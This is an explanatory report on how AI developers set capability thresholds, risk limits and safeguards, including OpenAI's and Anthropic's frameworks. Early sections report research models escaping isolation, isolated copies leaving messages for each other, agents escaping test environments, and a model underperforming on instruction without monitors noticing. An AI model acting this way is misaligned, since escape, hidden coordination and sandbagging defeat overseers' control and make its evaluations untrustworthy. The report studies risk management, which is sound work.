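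Releasing models rated Critical soon became routine. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the framework, most releases are expected to reuse earlier safeguards, so a threshold that delayed one model for weeks may hardly delay the next.

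### Harm before release and below the threshold

The July breach exposed a gap that a better decision about Astra could not have closed. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated below Critical. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The model got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Copies of the model that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also left messages for one another there.

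OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Any rule that assigns safeguards by estimated ability can fail this way, because a low estimate also removes the precautions that would have revealed the mistake.

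In September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, as an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had divided a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

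The safeguards differ by stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model outside the isolated environment, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters more.

Monitoring has already caught one escape, on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took 2.5 hours. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes of such an alert. After the incident, the company suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents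 in which its agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes.

### Releases A, B and C at a capability gate

A simple capability gate treats the three invented releases very differently from a limit on expected loss.

| Release | Capability score | Safeguards review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below the threshold | None | Pass |
| B | Just below the threshold | None | Pass |
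| C | Above the threshold | Required | Pass if reviewers find the safeguards adequate |

Nobody examines the likelihood of harm from A or B. Under OpenAI's framework, A's $1 billion loss would also be too small to count as severe, so the company might never test for the ability behind it. B's possible loss of $1 trillion is well above the minimum for severe harm, but its ability is slightly too low to trigger a review. B therefore passes, even though its 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe is ten times the limit under the single-step rule, which it failed.

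C gets all the scrutiny, although it has the lowest expected loss of the three if its safeguards work as claimed.

The reviewers still have to decide whether to believe the claimed 1,000-fold reduction. Astra's refusal tests give a rough idea of how hard that is to achieve. A model that refuses 91.5% of harmful requests lets through 8.5%, which is about a 12-fold reduction if attackers try only once. To reach 1,000-fold, other safeguards would have to stop all but about 1 in 85 of the remaining attempts. C's reviewers would not know from OpenAI's wording whether they need 1,000-fold or could accept tenfold.

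B's result depends on how the company handles scores near the threshold. An early alert like Google DeepMind's would probably catch B, as would the approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4. A would pass either way.

### What a capability score leaves out

The main advantage of a capability gate is that a company can test a model before anyone is harmed. OpenAI learned that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without having to wait for a cyberattack. Outside testers can also repeat such tests.

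High scores are stronger evidence than low ones. A working attack shows that the model can produce one, but a failed attempt may reflect poor instructions or weak tools. A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, its monitors did not notice. To account for this problem, the framework lets testers assume a cautious upper bound on ability.

Even a perfect capability test would cover only part of the risk. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues multiplied the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success, and the damage. A capability score mainly concerns the last two and is a poor guide to the others.

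Suppose one user in a million is a would-be attacker. A model with a billion users scores below the threshold and raises each attacker's yearly chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Another model scores above the threshold and raises the chance by 1 percentage point, but has only 1,000 users.

| | Widely used model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
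| Users | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Expected attackers | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.1% | 1% |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 1 | 0.00001 |

The widely used model causes 100,000 times as many attacks, yet only the restricted model needs a safeguards review. Vetting its 1,000 users would widen the gap.

OpenAI does consider exposure once a model crosses a threshold. Its reviewers can count restrictions on access as a safeguard, as they did with Astra. They must also reconsider a model already in use if a significant change in how the company offers it, such as publishing the weights, makes the earlier reports outdated. But a model can gain hundreds of millions of users without any change in its abilities or in how the company offers it. A company could allow for this by lowering the threshold for widely used models, though it would need to estimate how many attackers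 those models attract to decide how far to lower it.

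## Deriving capability thresholds from a stated risk limit

A company must decide how much risk it will tolerate before it can know how far to lower a capability threshold for a widely used model. Koessler and colleagues propose starting from that decision. The company states a limit on risk, works out the level of capability at which a model would exceed it, and uses that level as the threshold for day-to-day decisions.

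### Working backwards from a limit

Once the company has written down its limit, it builds a risk model by tracing the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to harm and estimating the probability of each step. It then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk reaches the limit. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use broad safety goals to judge whether power plants need new safety requirements.

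The risk estimates are as uncertain as they would be in a direct comparison with the limit. But the company can make them early, before it has a finished model to approve, and its staff can then check each new model with tests, whose results are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues still want the derived threshold to inform the decision, not settle it. A company might keep a threshold that is too high by its own risk estimate because the ability brings large benefits, or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

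Choosing the limit is partly a moral judgement, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to copy limits from one another, yet the yearly probabilities they accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A company that borrows a limit can therefore choose among figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

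### A worked derivation

Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone succeeds in a particular kind of attack with its model's help, and expects ten such attempts a year. When the chances are this small, the yearly chance is almost exactly the number of attempts times each attempt's chance of success. Each attempt can therefore have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

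Experts then estimate how often attempts would succeed with help from models at four levels of ability. All the figures are invented.

| Test score | Successes per million attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 30 |

The gate is 0.7, the highest score in the table that keeps the risk within the limit. A model that scores higher needs safeguards.

If the developer expects thirty attempts a year, each can have at most about a 3.3-in-a-million chance of success, and the gate falls to 0.6. If it expects ten attempts but wants a tenfold margin for error, the limit is one in a million per attempt, and the gate falls to 0.5. With thirty attempts and the same margin, even a score of 0.5 is too high, and the experts would have to consider weaker models.

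A capability threshold that was right at launch may be too high a year later, so the company has to repeat the derivation as the number of users changes.

The limit in this example also covers only one kind of attack, so the company would still need a limit on the total risk from all kinds.

### Pairing test scores with safeguards

A derived gate shows which models need safeguards, but not how good those safeguards must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the organisation SaferAI, adds that requirement by pairing two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are measurable signs of danger, such as a test score, and key control indicators are measurable signs of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. When a model reaches the threshold on a risk indicator, its safeguards must reach a matching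 threshold on a control indicator.

In the worked example, the developer may proceed if

attempts × success rate at that score × share of attempts that get past the safeguards ≤ limit

For a given number of attempts, choosing any two of the limit, the score and the safeguards determines the third. With ten attempts a year, the safeguards must stop these shares of attempts:

| Test score | No margin for error | Tenfold margin |
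|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | None | 67% |
| 0.7 | None | 90% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 97% |

These figures assume that the safeguards stop skilled and unskilled attackers equally often, and that nobody they stop tries again.

Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they often have to treat safeguard quality as fixed and limit the model's abilities. If its safeguards stop 67% of attempts, the developer in this example could release a model that scores 0.8 with no margin for error, but only one that scores 0.6 with a tenfold margin.

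They would like companies to eventually state limits as probability times severity. Until that is practical, they would accept a numerical probability for a harm described in words, such as a 10% cap on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, leaving mainly the tests for later. Developers would still have to search for dangers that the risk model missed. For example, a risk model that considers only what an AI model learned in training would miss the help the model could give after reading long documents that a user supplied.

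Of the three invented releases, release A would still pass under a capability threshold derived from the earlier limit of 1 in 100,000 on losses of $100 billion or more. Release B, which passed the simple capability gate, would exceed the new threshold. Release C's reviewers would know that its safeguards had to cut the risk 1,000-fold.

### GovAI's estimates for biological attacks

The worked example simply assumed a link between test scores and success rates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate such a link for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The study, published by the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six quantities:

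- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid being caught
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would become an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti based the estimates on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and surveys, then asked how they would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is crossed if, in a trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points. The second is crossed if a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

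| | Righetti (90% range) | Reviewers' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, before | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, after | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, before | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, after | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

These estimates assume no new safeguards. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, so the agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks. They also disagreed with each other, and for some quantities one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

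Much of the increase comes from effects that the trial would not measure. Righetti assumed that an AI able to teach graduates this task would also double the success rate of people with relevant doctorates, raise the general public's success rate tenfold, and make graduates and the general public twice as likely to try. If only the graduates' success rate changes, Righetti's central figures give a yearly risk of about 0.5% instead of 1.0%.

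Righetti calculates a risk from a test result, and a developer setting a gate would have to work backwards from a risk limit to a test result. Suppose the developer will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk, and that the risk rises in proportion to the trial result. With all of Righetti's assumptions, the gate is a rise of about 1 percentage point in the share of graduates who succeed. Without the unmeasured effects, it is about 3 points. Righetti assumes that about 1% of graduates would succeed without AI. To reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%, a trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group.

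Raman and colleagues suggest that companies favour such trials for biological and similar risks because nobody has reliable estimates for rare, severe events. But deriving a gate from a risk limit requires those estimates.

A larger survey asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for estimates without showing them Righetti's. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted safeguards and suppliers of genetic material had to screen orders.

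The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation tested OpenAI's o3 model, it already had. A developer with a limit of 1% a year would have found that o3 was already over its capability threshold. The developer might also have doubted the 1.5% figure, since experts who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also have misjudged how passing it would affect the risk of real attacks.

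### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, linked two public tests of hacking ability to the annual losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. One test consists of 40 security puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. Experts imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty, then estimated how it would change each quantity in the loss calculation.

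In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. An AI that could solve every task in both tests raised it further. At the 2025 level, the estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Those estimates came from the language model simulating experts, and the rationale in its output was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average.

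The simulated experts sometimes assigned less risk to an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told it could solve the easier ones too. This is a serious problem for deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit. If the estimated success rates at scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were 3, 12, 8 and 30 in a million, a limit of 10 in a million would allow scores of 0.5 and 0.7 but not 0.6.

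The nine human experts assessed only ransomware attacks on small businesses, and their estimates gave a total risk that rose steadily with AI ability. But they disagreed more about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage as the tasks became harder, and a gate meant to catch future models would depend on the harder tasks. Experts should also have been less sure of estimates that were far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between this distance and an expert's uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were probably much too confident or not confident enough.

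The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the probability that attackers get past the safeguards, which would make the calculation similar to the paired thresholds of Campos and colleagues.

### How far an error would move the gate

These estimates can be less accurate if risk rises steeply with the test score, because an error then moves the gate less. In the worked example, the success rate roughly triples with each 0.1 rise in the score, so a tenfold error in the estimated rate moves the gate by about 0.2. If the rate instead rose 100-fold with each 0.1, the same error would move the gate by only 0.05.

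The human and simulated experts' estimates on ransomware differed by more than tenfold in places. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic after AI crosses the thresholds is wider, with an upper end 85 times its lower end. In the worked example, a range that wide would make the gate uncertain by about 0.4, more than the whole span of scores in the table.

Estimates like these can show that a gate is far too high, or that the number of attempts matters more than a more precise test score, but they can't justify choosing a gate of 0.7 over one of 0.6. A developer that uses them should leave a large margin for error and accept that it will sometimes add safeguards to a harmless model. The margin should be larger for biological risks because, as Anterola and colleagues note, cybersecurity experts can check their judgements against decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts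 must mostly consider attacks that have never happened.

More testing may not narrow the range much if nobody knows what the scores mean for real attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot for SaferAI's cyber models, two groups of experts interpreted the same scores differently. The pilot suggested that the greatest uncertainty about AI risks might be over which measurements matter in practice. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that hands-on skill and variable data make AI's contribution hard to measure in biology too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that public tests usually come with sample questions that outsiders can analyse, but that companies disclosed too little about their other biological tests for anyone to tell what the results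 meant.

Studies that compare people's success with and without AI would measure the link more directly. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage, and that a trial can cover only AI systems that already exist. Tests also become too easy, as OpenAI found with Astra. A company that derived its gate from the old test would then need new expert estimates for a harder one.

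### How few companies state a limit

Companies can derive a capability threshold only if they have a risk limit to start from. SaferAI scored 12 policies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, and all of them scored below 25% on setting such a limit. Across all 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

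A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. It would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes setting a risk limit. That is the lowest score of the four areas, so copying competitors would help a company less in this area than in the others.

SaferAI scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. It also took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and several of the same people worked on both, so a company could lose points for managing risk differently from that framework. But it is easy to check whether a policy contains a numerical limit, and the spring 2026 thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared were still stated in words, not numbers.

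Companies have reasons to avoid stating their risk limit as a number. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and breaking a numerical limit would be easier to prove than breaking a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A number would also make it obvious when a company had relaxed its standards. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks without clear justification.

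Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell how much risk a company is accepting. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit through a democratic process. Until then, they want companies to consult the public, publish their own limits and justify any that differ significantly from the norms in other industries.

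## How the quality of safeguards enters the decision

A company has to decide how much credit to give its safeguards before it can compare residual risk with a limit. It can treat them as a multiplier that lowers the likelihood of harm, treat them as a gate with its own minimum standard, or require evidence of a set strength that they work. The decision about Release C depends heavily on this choice because its developer claims that safeguards cut the risk 1,000-fold.

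### Safeguards as a multiplier

The simplest way to account for safeguards is to multiply the likelihood of harm without them by the share of attempts that get through. For C, that is 1 in 100 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic similarly breaks down the risk from misaligned models into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs and the fraction of harm that safeguards do not mitigate. thezvi accepts the equation as true by definition, "if you could measure these things".

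A single multiplier leaves out the chance that the safeguards don't work at all. Suppose that chance is 5% for C:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

The yearly chance of catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 5.1 in 10,000, and the expected loss rises from $10 million to about $510 million. C now fails the $150 million limit, and its chance of catastrophe is about 51 times the severity-first limit of 1 in 100,000. The correction has the same form as the one for a safety report whose argument may be flawed.

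Nearly all of this risk comes from the 5% chance of total failure. If the developer made the safeguards 1,000 times stronger but left that chance unchanged, the expected loss would fall only to $500 million. Halving the chance of total failure would cut the loss to about $260 million. To meet the $150 million limit, the developer would need to reduce that chance to about 1.4%. The severity-first limit is stricter: even if C's safeguards stopped every attack whenever they worked, their chance of total failure could be no more than 1 in 1,000.

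### Safeguards as a gate

A company can also set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers, automated filters that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI requires its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and to set a threshold for its effectiveness.

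When filters and the security of the model's weights must each meet a separate standard, a strong filter cannot make up for weak security. This is sensible because a filter on the company's own products does not restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

But a fixed standard doesn't account for how dangerous the model was to begin with. Suppose a company requires a 100-fold reduction in risk. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe before safeguards could pass with a remaining chance of 1 in 1,000. Another model with a 1 in a million chance would fail if its safeguards reduced the risk only 50-fold, even though its remaining chance would be 1 in 50 million. Companies partly address this by raising the standard as models become more capable. For models that could help create novel weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends protection against well-funded teams as well as individuals.

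A standard based on an existing product can also become outdated. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendations for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

### Safeguards as a claim that needs evidence

Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need. It now considers such lists too rigid and instead sets out what developers should be able to show. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that neither its products nor theft of its model weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

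OpenAI also describes safeguards as claims. A developer might claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access to the model will not misuse it. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, a test of the filter does not show whether the company has vetted its users well.

The weakness of this approach is that "strong" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments.

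For some claims, reviewers could state the required strength as a number. If a share *r* of attempts gets through and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts gets through. With 300, they could show only that no more than about 1 in 100 does. C's developer would therefore need thousands of failed attempts to back its claim, and the testers would have to be as skilled as the attackers.

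In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that could find weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal in October, based on a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Setting the goal in advance made it harder to choose a standard that suited the result, though Anthropic still judged its own success. Outside testers remain valuable. Anthropic's August risk report gave thezvi the impression that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new weaknesses than the company's other sources.

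### When several layers fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards. A May 2025 report from Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI calls its combination of alignment, isolated environments, blocking and monitoring "defense in depth".

If each of three layers lets through 10% of attempts, it is tempting to multiply:

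0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That would give C its 1,000-fold reduction. But the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If they don't, the analyst has to multiply the first layer's failure rate by the second layer's rate *among attempts that passed the first*, and so on.

A shared cause can make those later rates much higher. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one fault disables all three layers, and that they otherwise fail independently:

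0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

About 1.1% of attempts now get through on average, 11 times as many as before. A fourth layer that stopped 90% of the remaining attempts would reduce this only to about 1.01%, because the same fault would disable it too.

Layers can also fail together without any fault, simply because some attackers are better than others. Suppose 90% of attempts come from unskilled attackers, who have a 5% chance of getting past each layer, and 10% come from skilled attackers, who have a 55% chance. Each layer still lets through 10% overall, but all three let through

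0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

| How C's three layers fail | Share that gets through | C's yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| With a 1% chance of a shared fault | 1.1% | 1.1 in 10,000 | $110 million |
| More often against skilled attackers | 1.7% | 1.7 in 10,000 | $168 million |

In all three versions of C, each layer would stop about 90% of attempts, or slightly less, if tested alone. Only the version with independent layers meets the severity-first limit, and the version with skilled attackers also fails the $150 million limit. Testing the layers together would reveal the problem with skilled attackers, but finding a shared fault also requires checking what the layers depend on, such as a common setting or user list.

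### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a shared fault of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-misuse classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

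The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging that would have let staff find them later. Multiplying the failure rates of blocking and monitoring would have badly underestimated the chance of losing both. A rule like aviation's, which bans designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, would have kept one setting from disabling both safeguards.

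The vetting of contractors was also weaker than it should have been. Outside vendors did it, and Anthropic found that many of their checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the human users had written during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

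The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi doubts that short conversations are so reassuring, because an attacker might be stuck on a single problem that one answer could solve. The review was broad, but staff read only the transcripts a model had flagged, so the review's finding depends on how many dangerous conversations the model missed.

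Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The original rating came from a report that had not considered the feedback platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, places this change in the category of known chemical and biological weapons.

A risk rating can rise even when no misuse is found. Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Giving C's safeguards a 5% chance of not working follows the same reasoning, but Anthropic did not publish a number. thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low", so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or rose 100-fold.

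The Next Web describes a separate failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers in place. The company learned of the failure from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Tests of a filter's strength would not have caught either problem, because the filter wasn't running. In C's case, if 1% of would-be attackers had access without safeguards, the expected loss would be $110 million, the same as with a 1% chance of a shared fault. A developer that claims a 1,000-fold reduction therefore needs evidence that its safeguards cover practically all use, including use by contractors and staff.

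### How the baseline changes marginal risk

So far, C's residual risk has been an absolute figure. A developer may instead ask how much risk C adds to a world that already contains other dangerous tools. Suppose C's safeguards cut the risk only tenfold, and every would-be attacker uses C once it is available. The yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack is then 10 in 10,000. The chance without C depends on what those attackers could use instead.

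| Baseline | Chance without C | Chance that C adds | Added expected loss | Under a $150 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 9.9 in 10,000 | $990 million | Fail |
| The developer's previous model | 8 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | $200 million | Fail |
| A rival's latest model | 9.5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | $50 million | Pass |

The model and its safeguards are the same in every row. A developer allowed to choose its baseline after seeing these results could decide whether C passed.

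OpenAI uses more than one baseline. It identifies dangerous abilities by comparison with the tools of 2021, but when its reviewers decide whether the safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

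Fixing the baseline at a past date stops it from rising each time a rival releases a model, but such a baseline becomes harder to use over time, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would be today if AI had stopped improving in 2021 or 2023. A baseline that includes rivals' models better reflects what attackers can get, but it lets other companies' decisions weaken the standard.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow when competitors are careless

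Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause for this situation. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must meet these conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
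- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Under its previous policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some commitments depend on competitors. These conditional commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that meet its threshold for automating AI research.

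| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
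| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

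These clauses may already matter, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The first commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it now matters whether the company has clear evidence of a lead.

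Anthropic must publish more of its reasoning if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve the risk report.

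### Whether one company's laxity excuses the next

Anthropic says its change responds to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others released models with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy. OpenAI gives the narrower reason that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere.

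That reason is strongest when attackers can easily switch models. If attackers would all use the model with the weakest safeguards, a company that strictly limits its own slightly better-protected model prevents almost no attacks and may block legitimate researchers.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Under such a clause, each company can cite another's weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own. Suppose five companies each release a model like C and attackers do not switch between them. If safeguards cut each model's risk 1,000-fold, the total yearly chance of catastrophe is about 0.5 in 10,000. If one company cuts the risk only tenfold, the total rises to 10.4 in 10,000. If the other four then relax their safeguards, one at a time, to a 20-fold reduction, the total reaches 30 in 10,000, even though each of the four is still twice as protective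 as the first company.

Each of the four adds the same 4.9 in 10,000. But the first increases the total by 47% and the last by 20%, because the earlier changes have raised the baseline. A company that measured its effect as a percentage would find it easier to justify relaxing its safeguards after others had done so.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless company keeps safeguards from falling below that company's level, but it allows everyone else to move most of the way there. The condition about overall risk could stop this if OpenAI defined a "meaningful" increase in absolute terms and counted all changes since a fixed date, but it does neither. Anthropic's disclosures would make a similar slide easier to see, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. But it sets no level of absolute risk at which the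 comparison with competitors stops being an acceptable reason to proceed.

How much these clauses reduce safety depends largely on how readily attackers switch models, and neither policy includes an estimate of that. Without such an estimate, a company has little basis for claiming that weaker safeguards would leave overall risk unchanged. It could instead keep an absolute limit on the risk from its own models and use marginal risk only to choose among releases that meet that limit. Anthropic gave up a commitment of that kind because it bound only Anthropic, and the company now says its recommendations would work best if third parties applied them to every frontier developer.

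## Overall risk judgements weighed against benefits

Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish a judgement about risk instead of meeting an absolute limit. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report in which it assesses how much catastrophic risk remains with its safeguards in place and explains whether the benefits of its work justify that risk.

### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

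Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the capability thresholds of the earlier if-then policy, but the strictest safeguards attached to those thresholds are now recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 (2026) lists these recommendations beside the company's own plans.

The two lists differ sharply for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model will not significantly help even a team backed by a leading state cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its AI development, test alignment systematically and publish findings. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but it doesn't guarantee any level of safety for AI this advanced.

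Most of Anthropic's unconditional promises concern procedure. A Risk Report must cover every released model, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those covered in earlier reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, so that some staff can object if the public version is misleading.

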